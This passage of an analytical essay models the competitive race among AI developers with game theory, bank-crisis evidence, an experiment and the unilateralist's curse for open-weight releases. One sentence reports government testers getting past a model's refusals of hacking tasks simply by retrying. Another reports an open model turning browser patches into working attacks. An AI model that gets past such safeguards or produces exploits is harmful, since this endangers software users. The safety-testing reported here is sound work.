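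These figures are not comparable with the break-even risk, so they do not show that Amodei would accept a 10 percent chance of death for the sake of a product. The estimates cover everything that AI might do over many years, whoever builds it, whereas the break-even calculation concerns the risk that one release adds. A leader could put the total at 20 percent and still believe that their own next model adds almost nothing, or even that a careful company reduces the danger by taking part. Definitions of doom also differ, as some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, put the risk at 10 to 20 percent in August 2026 and said that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

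Executives also lose little by giving a frightening estimate of the risk, and it may even make their product sound important. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the argument over apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives become extremely rich.

Häggström argues that these leaders have discussed the danger so often that nobody can still say they are unaware of it. Barnett's view that ignorance is the main problem can then hold only in a narrower sense, that leaders know the risk exists but misjudge its size or their own ability to manage it. Their statements also show that a person can believe they have a substantial chance of dying from AI and keep building it. The statements don't show what that person would do without rivals, because none of these leaders has ever been in that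 position.

### Risking other people's lives

Häggström objects to the lack of consent as well as the size of the risk. He imagines a taxi driver who comes to a drawbridge that has begun to lift and suggests jumping it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills the driver, the passenger and the passenger's family. The passenger has some protection because the driver would die too, and the driver at least asks first. Häggström writes that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his models might endanger.

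Better incentives would not remove this objection. A leader whose personal limit on risk equaled the public's average would still impose the risk on people who wanted a lower limit and who, unlike astronauts, could not choose whether to take it.

But Häggström accepts that consent in the medical sense would be unworkable. If every person had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Amodei agrees at least that society "must have a say", and gives this as one reason for slowing down.

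Amodei and Häggström disagree about what a company owes the public. Amodei has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. He would like a wait of 60 to 90 days, but only if competitors have to do the same. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14 days for each of six model generations adds up to 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever others do.

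### Bankers who lost their own money

Nobody can test by experiment whether the fear of extinction makes executives careful. The banking crisis of 2008 is a partial substitute, because many bank chiefs had a large part of their wealth in their own banks and stood to lose it if the banks failed.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, tested whether those stakes had made the banks safer. They studied 98 large American banks, 95 of which had complete pay data, and calculated how much each chief executive stood to gain or lose at the end of 2006 from a 1 percent move in the bank's share price. They then compared this with the bank's results in the crisis, controlling for factors such as its size and earlier share performance. The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay.

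Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with share returns that were 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008, and a return on equity that was 10.5 points lower. The pattern held when they excluded investment banks, but it was weaker when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars. It is therefore safer to conclude that large stakes didn't help than that they did harm.

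The chief executives evidently did not see the crash coming. More than three-quarters reported no sales of their shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had used financial contracts to hedge against a fall. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million, and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the most likely explanation is that the executives took risks they believed would pay off for shareholders and themselves, and were wrong.

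Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, dispute the idea that such losses clear the executives' pay of blame. They added up what the five top executives at each of two failed investment banks had taken out between 2000 and 2008:

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
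| **Total taken out** | **about $1.4 billion** | **about $1 billion** |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |

Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million on paper, measured from the peak share price, but had received about $520 million from bonuses and share sales. Neither bank could reclaim bonuses paid for profits that later vanished. Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold all their shares. But they argue that an executive who can cash out every year has a reason to improve this year's results in ways that risk a disaster later, even if the executive would lose a lot in it.

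The objection that executives may have already cashed out their pay is much weaker for extinction, because they would not be alive to spend the money. It applies better to a cyberattack or an epidemic that they survive, because the company's later losses don't reduce the money they have already taken out.

The mistake that Fahlenbrach and Stulz describe applies more readily to AI developers. Bankers had decades of data on loans and defaults, and strong personal reasons to study them, but still misjudged the danger. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from. But AI leaders talk openly about the disaster they fear, and people may take more care with their lives than with their fortunes. The banks also had competitors, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention that some chief executives may have feared losing their jobs if their banks didn't grow as fast as the market wanted.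 The crisis is therefore better evidence that a large personal stake can fail to make people cautious enough than of how often it would fail for a developer with no rivals.

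## Why might developers who share the risk still race?

A developer with no rivals can avoid a danger by waiting, but if it has a rival, the rival may go first and bring the danger anyway. This argument usually starts from *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Taking more precautions makes a disaster less likely if a team wins, but it also slows the team down, so a careful team may lose to a careless one. Only the winner's precautions affect everyone's safety.

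Economists have since built many models on this idea, and the results differ on two important points. In some models, a worse potential disaster makes competitors more careful, while in others it makes no difference. Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in some models but less dangerous in one.

### How the catastrophe drops out

The economist David Tan gives the starkest version of the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He describes a preemption race, in which going first is worth so much that each player acts earlier than it would alone. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower.

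As before, I is the cost of deploying, D is the cost of ruin to each player, and π is the probability that deployment is safe. V is the value of the prize and S is the share of it that goes to the follower. The leader can expect

(1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

and the follower can expect

S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

The follower doesn't pay for deployment, but a catastrophe ruins it just the same, so the term (1 − π) · D appears in both lines. A player will try to go first if the leader's line is larger than the follower's. When we set the two equal, the catastrophe terms cancel, leaving

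(1 − 2S) · π · V = I

A player therefore races once the prize is worth more than

I / ((1 − 2S) · π)

and D is no longer in the formula. Suppose deployment has a 90 percent chance of being safe and costs 1, and the follower gets nothing.

| | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize at which leading beats following | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Prize at which the leader breaks even | 12.2 | 112.2 |

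With a prize of 10 and a catastrophe that does 100 in damage, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower 10. If the damage is 1,000, the leader expects to lose 92 and the follower 100. Going first is better by 8 in both cases.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect a net loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the break-even prize rises while the racing threshold stays the same. The result holds even if the rival has less to lose, since each player compares its own loss from leading with its own loss from following.

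Tan concludes that even a smaller AI disaster that frightened everybody wouldn't slow such a race unless it led governments to change the rewards and penalties. Shah, by contrast, based much of his optimism on warning signs that researchers would not ignore. In Tan's formula, a warning could still have a small effect by making deployment look less safe. If it cut both players' estimate of safety from 90 to 50 percent, the racing threshold would rise only from 1.11 to 2.

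Holding back in Tan's race doesn't protect a developer the way it protects a country under nuclear deterrence. A country that decides against a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the full harm of a nuclear war counts against striking.

### The developer that trusts itself more

So far both players are equally likely to deploy safely. If a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, its advantage from going first, with no prize for second place, becomes

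π(self) · V − I + D · (π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". The cost of the catastrophe appears in the formula again, but now it encourages the developer to race. Suppose the developer puts its own chance of deploying safely at 90 percent and its rival's at 85 percent. If a catastrophe costs 100, the premium is 5, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the developer would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the premium rises to 50.

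The same term discourages a developer from going first if it trusts its rival more than itself. With the two estimates swapped, the developer would go first only for a prize of at least about 7 if a catastrophe meant a loss of 100, and about 60 if it meant a loss of 1,000. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore encourage or discourage racing, depending on whom the developer considers more careful.

Developers who share the risk may still race if each believes it is safer than its rivals. Two rivals can both believe this, though at most one can be right. Tan thinks Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their part in the race this way. Musk, for instance, presented xAI as a correction to competitors whose systems he considered misaligned. The belief is convenient for anyone who wants to build AI anyway, which is a reason to distrust it, but it isn't always wrong. If a rival really would deploy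 a more dangerous system, the safer developer reduces the risk by deploying first.

### How sure is the developer about its rival?

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the developer does not. Let q be the probability of that, and suppose that nothing happens to either company if neither deploys. The expected loss from waiting is then only q · (1 − π) · D. With no prize for second place, the developer goes first once the prize is worth more than

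(I + (1 − q) · (1 − π) · D) / π

For the same example, this gives the following thresholds:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out completely only in the top row. If that loss is 1,000, a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold elevenfold. The worse the catastrophe, the more a small chance of the rival holding back should restrain the developer.

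Tan accepts part of this. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, he expects the leader to go back to asking whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. But he warns that near the end of the race, monitoring could lead a company to rush out an unsafe system if it sees that its rival is about to deploy.

Developers also have less reason to race when second place is worth more. In the example, the racing threshold doubles to 2.2 if the follower gets a quarter of the prize and reaches 5.6 at 40 percent. At an equal split, nobody has a reason to go first. Tan favors sharing the prize through a windfall clause, a commitment by the winner to give away part of any enormous profits. But few companies would promise a rival enough to raise the threshold to the level that is best for both players together, which would take about 48 percent of the prize if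 a catastrophe costs 100 and nearly 50 percent if it costs 1,000.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a similar feature to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A company that loses the race but escapes disaster receives a fraction, 1 − e, of the winner's prize. When e is 1, the loser gets nothing. When e is 0, a rival's safe victory is worth as much to a company as its own, so the company gains nothing by cutting its precautions. The value of e depends on what developers are racing for. If the first company to build AGI could dominate everyone else, e would be close to 1. But today several companies sell strong models side by side, and being second in that market is still worth a lot.

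Deterrence also returns if the company that deploys bears some of the loss alone, for example by forfeiting a deposit for skipping a safety check. The follower doesn't bear that loss, so the loss still matters when a company compares deploying with following.

### When holding back is stable

If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a prize of 10 is inside Tan's suicide region and a prize of 20 is above it. The table shows what a developer can expect for each prize. If both developers try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

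| | Prize of 10 | Prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys and the rival holds back | −2 | 7 |
| It holds back and the rival deploys | −10 | −10 |
| Both try to deploy | −6 | −1.5 |

With a prize of 20, the developer does better by deploying whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if neither deployed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a prize of 10, the developer should do whatever it expects the rival to do. This is a coordination game, in which it is stable for both to race or for both to hold back.

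The game changes from one type to the other at a prize of 12.2, the leader's break-even point. So throughout Tan's suicide region, mutual restraint would also be stable if each developer expected the other to hold back. A worse catastrophe makes that region larger.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach the more hopeful conclusion that cooperation can be stable once the expected loss from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan responds that Abraham and colleagues describe players who haven't started racing yet, whereas his own players are already racing and take their rival's acceleration for granted. The two sides agree on much of the arithmetic and mainly disagree about whether developers can still expect restraint from each other.

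Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing isn't in the racers' own interest. They write mostly about countries, especially the United States and China. They suggest that people who favour racing have payoffs like these in mind: each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does. If a lone racer got less than 3, restraint would be stable, because neither side would gain by racing alone.

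Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the payoff from racing is lower because racing makes several catastrophes more likely. Humans might lose control of the AI, or the winners might use it to seize power. A frightened rival might start a war to stop the leader from finishing. Rapid disruption might wear down institutions until they collapse, or people might gradually hand so much over to machines that they can't take it back. These dangers depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others.

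They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. A country's behaviour also affects its opponent's, so a side that starts racing because it expects the other to race may cause the race it feared. For a developer, this means that q in the earlier formula depends partly on its own behaviour.

Governments can influence their rivals through treaties, inspections and threats. Companies have fewer such tools, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that they might restrain each other even if they only care about profit. In the paper's model, two companies continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a company can go. There is no danger unless a company gets ahead of safety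 research, in which case a disaster may end both companies' profits for good.

A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g and their profits grow faster by (1 − g) · (α − β). When the danger of racing is below (1 − g) · (α − β), the companies race. When it is above (1 − g) · α, it is no longer stable for both to race permanently, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. Between the two values, racing and restraint are both stable.

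In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α to 2, β to 1 and g to one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. They set the danger at 0.9, between those limits. If both companies start level with safety research, each values permanent restraint at 0.40 times its current profit and permanent racing at about 0.34 times. Both would prefer restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

Companies that share the risk can deter each other from racing by threatening to race in response. Each keeps pace with safety research as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever moves faster. The threat is weaker if companies can hide their progress, because one that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival notices. At medium levels of danger, restraint may then last only if the rival notices quickly, but when the danger is high enough, it lasts however long the rival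 takes to notice.

Greater danger makes these companies more careful, which is the opposite of Tan's result. They can slow down, watch each other and respond, while a player in Tan's race assumes that its rival has already decided to deploy. The model that fits better may change over time, because companies that are years away from a dangerous system have many more chances to respond to each other than two companies that could both deploy next week.

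### The least careful developer sets the level

Not all developers weigh the danger equally. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, considers players who each decide how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve a player's chance of winning. But if even one player goes past an unknown limit, the technology destroys everyone.

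Suppose one player is stricter than the others. Its restraint doesn't make anyone safer, because the danger depends only on the loosest player's restrictions. If the stricter player relaxes its rules to match, it becomes more likely to win and the danger stays the same. Every player has this incentive, so they all end up equally loose. How loose depends only on the player that most wants to win.

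Polborn's historical example is the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than any chance of ending humanity. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued after calculations put the risk slightly lower. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the risk that precisely, because the danger was that the physicists were using the wrong theory. Physicists did make such mistakes, and an early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated.

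Polborn also works out the risk for a simple case in which the danger rises evenly as restrictions loosen. The lowest stable probability of a catastrophe is

1 / (1 + (N² / (N − 1)) · (1 + v / N) / (α · v))

In this formula, N is the number of players, and v is the value of winning to the keenest player, as a fraction of what that player would lose in a catastrophe. The parameter α measures how much stronger technology improves a player's odds of winning. If a player's technology is 10 percent stronger than its only rival's, its odds of winning are about 1.3 to 1 when α is 3 and about 17 to 1 when α is 30.

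If α is 3, two developers that both consider a catastrophe 100 times as bad as winning is good will run a risk of 0.7 percent. If a developer that considers a catastrophe only ten times as bad replaces one of them, both will run a risk of 6.7 percent, even though the other developer's view hasn't changed. For this second pair, the risk is 42 percent if α is 30, although even the keener developer still considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good.

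These are the best stable outcomes, but it is also stable for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because no single player can reduce the danger by being stricter. Polborn expects players to coordinate on the best outcome when they can, for example if they move one after another.

### Are two rivals worse than ten?

In Polborn's model, risk is highest with two developers. A lone developer has nobody to beat and stays within the limits it knows to be safe. With α at 3 and v at 0.1, the risk is 6.7 percent for two developers, 6.1 percent for three and about 3 percent for ten. A developer with one rival can often win by being slightly stronger, but a developer with nine rivals would probably still lose. It therefore has less reason to take an extra risk, since its own death would be just as bad however many others died too.

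A year later, Polborn came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk rises.

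Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they race to build AGI even though it has a negative expected value for them. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is very close to Tan's reasoning, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' analysis, companies race at an expected loss only when there are enough competitors.

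Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can make an industry with few companies safer, because the companies can spend more on safety without falling behind. A government that restricted such an industry's chip supply could therefore make it more dangerous.

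The two models differ because they are based on different assumptions about where the danger comes from. In the 2025 model, all developers face the same unknown limit, so ten developers with the same restrictions are no more dangerous than two. A developer that loosens its restrictions adds all of the extra danger itself. The only drawback of precautions is that they weaken a developer's position in the contest. In the 2026 model, precautions use resources that a developer could have used to move faster. With more companies in the race, each is less likely to finish first, so its own safety work is less likely to be what protects it.

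Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more companies make the race worse. In Gan's example, the chance of a catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures aren't forecasts. In this version, each company's share of the danger shrinks as others join. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

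It therefore seems reasonable to worry about having many companies when each one's system could independently cause a catastrophe. Polborn's earlier result applies better when the danger depends on the most advanced or least restricted system.

Gan also separates two reasons why companies race. One is the externality, since each company ignores what a catastrophe would cost its competitors. The other is the contest, since a company that speeds up takes customers from its competitors without adding anything to the industry's total. Gan measures both by how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it:

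| Three companies | Required reduction in accumulated danger per month of delay |
|---|---|
| One rule for all of them | 0.25 points |
| Separate decisions, no advantage from speed | 0.75 points |
| Separate decisions, with an advantage from speed | 8.3 points |

On these assumptions, the contest does far more harm than the externality, but they reinforce each other. Under a common rule, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. Removing the contest accounts for 91 percent of that improvement if it is removed before the externality and 39 percent if it is removed after, an average of 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75. Even so, a race can be very dangerous when every company fears a catastrophe, because a company will slow down only if that fear outweighs the customers it would lose.

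Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think one careful company could slow down the rest if it can convince them that it is committed to moving slowly. Gan is less optimistic. With two companies, a small slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down too. With three, this happens only if the prize is more than three times what each company would keep without winning it, and with four, the prize must be more than eight times that amount. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. Even when the others slow down, Gan finds that they do so by less than the first company, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

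### What people did in a simulated race

In all these models, developers calculate carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them to play competing technology companies, with 338 people in the main analysis.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players shared the prize.

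A player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned, rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The results supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. These were that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

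The null result for the size of the risk may be partly due to the game's rules. In a nine-round game that is otherwise level, a player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half. That move carries a 10 percent risk of a setback in the 90 percent group and a 6.7 percent risk in the 60 percent group, so it is well worth making in both. Doubling or tripling the maximum risk matters much more to a player who makes unsafe moves throughout.

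Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in exploratory analyses. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one, for players who were level in the race and had just played safe themselves. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this pattern was weaker. After rounds in which both players had played safe, race position had a statistically significant effect only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. People who began with an unsafe move were more likely to make others later.

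These patterns fit the idea that companies respond to each other more than to the danger, and they resemble the threats in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They don't show that one player's unsafe move caused the next, because both players' choices depended on everything that had happened before. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played alone.

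The experiment also doesn't test Tan's cancellation effect, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. A private risk should deter people better than a shared one, because they can avoid it by playing safe. That makes the frequent unsafe play in all three groups somewhat worrying, but the players were risking a small payment rather than their lives.

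### Building a model and publishing one

These races are mostly about building a powerful system and putting it to use. A company can win one without publishing its model's weights, because it can sell hosted access instead. The pressure to publish weights comes from a different contest, in which companies compete to have developers build on their models. Second place in that contest is worth a good deal, because users can download several open models and switch between them easily. In Tan's terms, S is well above zero, which restores some of the deterrent.

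Publishing can also weaken the race to build. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen under a common rule. Gan points out that real releases help less because they come late, companies keep some of their research private, and foreign competitors can use what they publish. An open-weight release may also reveal little about how the company trained the model. The only danger in Gan's model is that AI escapes human control, so the analysis leaves out criminal use of published AI.

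Most developers would survive such misuse but would still face any lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Unlike a shared catastrophe, these consequences fall only on the company that published the model, leaving it worse off relative to its rivals. They may be small compared with the harm, but a developer can avoid them by keeping its weights private.

The argument that somebody else will do it anyway is easier to check for publication. If an equally capable open model is already available, a second one adds little danger, so the argument is good from society's point of view as well as the developer's. The argument is weaker if the rival model is only expected. A developer that publishes six months before anyone else gives attackers six months they wouldn't otherwise have had, and the rival might have decided not to publish.

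It is also easier to tell whether companies are keeping an agreement not to publish weights, because a company can hide a fast research programme for months but can't secretly offer its weights to the public. But nobody can undo a breach, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down again after racing. Polborn's point about the least careful player also applies especially strongly here, because a single open-weight release gives the model to everyone, including people whom all the other developers would have refused.

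## What happens when any one of several developers can release?

The developer most willing to publish a model's weights decides for all the others. It may be the most willing because it has underestimated the danger the most, even if it is neither greedy nor in a race.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if any member of a group can take a step alone, the step will be taken too often, even when all the members want what is best for everyone, because the most optimistic one decides. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

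### From one developer to ten

Suppose that N developers have equally capable models, and that publishing one would have a true value V for the world, with benefits and harms added together. Nobody knows V. Each developer's estimate equals V plus a random error, and it publishes if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, the chance that a particular developer publishes by mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V)

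where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

Now suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes only if it overestimates V by more than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The table's last column covers the opposite case, in which publication would be good for the world.

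| Developers | Someone publishes when V is −1 | Nobody publishes when V is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82% | almost never |

None of these developers is selfish or biased, since each is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it. But the most optimistic of ten overestimates V by about 1.5 on average, and that developer's estimate determines whether the model is released. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

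The result depends on how large the errors are compared with the harm. If V is −3 and the errors stay the same size, the chance that at least one of ten developers publishes is only about 1 percent. If the errors also triple, the chance returns to 82 percent. Errors about rare disasters could well be that large, because developers have little data to correct them.

A harmful release doesn't require selfish developers, but selfishness can make one more likely. In an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, note that a self-interested actor can go wrong because its interests differ from everyone else's or because it overestimates its own gain. Suppose each developer gives its expected profit from publishing the same weight as 0.5 of value to the world. It then publishes whenever its estimate of V is above −0.5, and the chance that one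 of five makes the harmful release rises from 58 to 84 percent. If all five instead sell subscriptions and would lose that much by publishing, the chance falls to 29 percent. The optimism of people who found AI companies would raise it again.

### Which remedies could competing companies use?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share what they know, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or defer to a group or institution. The next table applies several such rules to five developers, under the same assumptions as before.

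| Rule | Harmful release (V = −1) goes ahead | Good release (V = +1) doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each publishes only if its estimate is above about 1.1 | 8% | 5% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

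In the model, sharing information works best because the five errors largely cancel out. Companies could exchange the results of their safety tests, and government testers can help. The UK AI Security Institute gave models from several companies the same hacking tests and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), so every developer could see the same evidence. Full sharing is harder because companies guard their methods, and a detailed account of how a model helps attackers may itself be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people often still disagree when they have the same facts.

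A company can demand stronger evidence before publishing without talking to its rivals. It has reason to do so because its decision to publish matters only if everyone else with a similar model has decided against it, and in that case it has probably overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold when V, the true value of publishing, is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a standard deviation of 1. If there are two developers, each should publish only if its estimate of V is above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1.

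If four developers all use the higher bar, the chance that at least one of them makes a release worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 percent, but they also miss a release worth +1 about 6 percent of the time. The chance of the harmful release is 21 percent if one of the four keeps releasing on any estimate above zero, and 42 percent if only one adopts the higher bar. A developer that is cautious alone therefore gives up users but reduces the danger only slightly. It also has to guess how many other developers have a similar model.

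Deferring to a group has worked among scientists. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in 1975. Companies would find this harder because they have more money at stake. Sellers of hosted access might also vote against open weights to protect their business. The 2013 paper warns that better coordination can strengthen groups that already have too much power, and a few leading developers who agreed never to publish might be such a group.

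It is also unclear who should vote. If only developers with a sufficiently capable model can take part, the vote excludes anyone who decided not to build one because it seemed too dangerous, as well as the public, who would bear most of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a participant who plans to ignore the result should have a vote.

Companies could defer to the law instead, but the law may not require them to hold back. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions that the US government recently debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Even if the United States had passed one, Chinese developers could have kept publishing. When national laws differ, the unilateralist's curse reappears among countries, and the most permissive country's law determines whether a model can be released.

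A company could also imagine how other developers would vote, and publish only if it thinks most would approve. Their own reluctance to publish is weak evidence of how they would vote, since they may only be protecting their subscription revenue. Of these remedies, shared testing and a higher bar for publishing are the most realistic for companies acting voluntarily. A binding vote needs an outside body with authority over every developer.

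### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder version of the unilateralist's curse when people can reverse a bad decision. A company can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall weights it has published. The safeguards in published models do little to limit the damage. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

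Some dangers also become clear only after a model is published. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did so for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The simple model probably exaggerates the problem by treating the developers' errors as independent. Real developers read the same research and rely on many of the same tests. If half of the variation in their errors comes from such common sources, the chance that at least one of ten makes the harmful release falls from 82 to 54 percent. If they all make exactly the same error, a harmful release is no more likely with ten developers than with one.

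Shared errors also make the remedies less useful. When their errors are half shared, five developers who average their estimates still make the harmful release about 10 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. If a popular test overlooks a danger, all the developers who rely on it can make the same mistake.

The first company to reach a new level of capability is, for a while, the only one that can release a model at that level. As others catch up, each makes its own decision, so the chance that at least one mistakenly releases a model grows even if the first company stays just as cautious. After one company has released its model, later releases of similar models matter much less, so the harm from the first release depends on how soon another company would otherwise have released a similar one.

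### How far behind are open models?

AISI found that the leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests during most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched only a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because there were fewer of them.

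The newest estimate of the gap in hacking ability is slightly longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The longer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because Barry and AISI used different measures.

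The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's estimate, found that it has averaged four months since January 2026, and Mozilla calculated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The most recent figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

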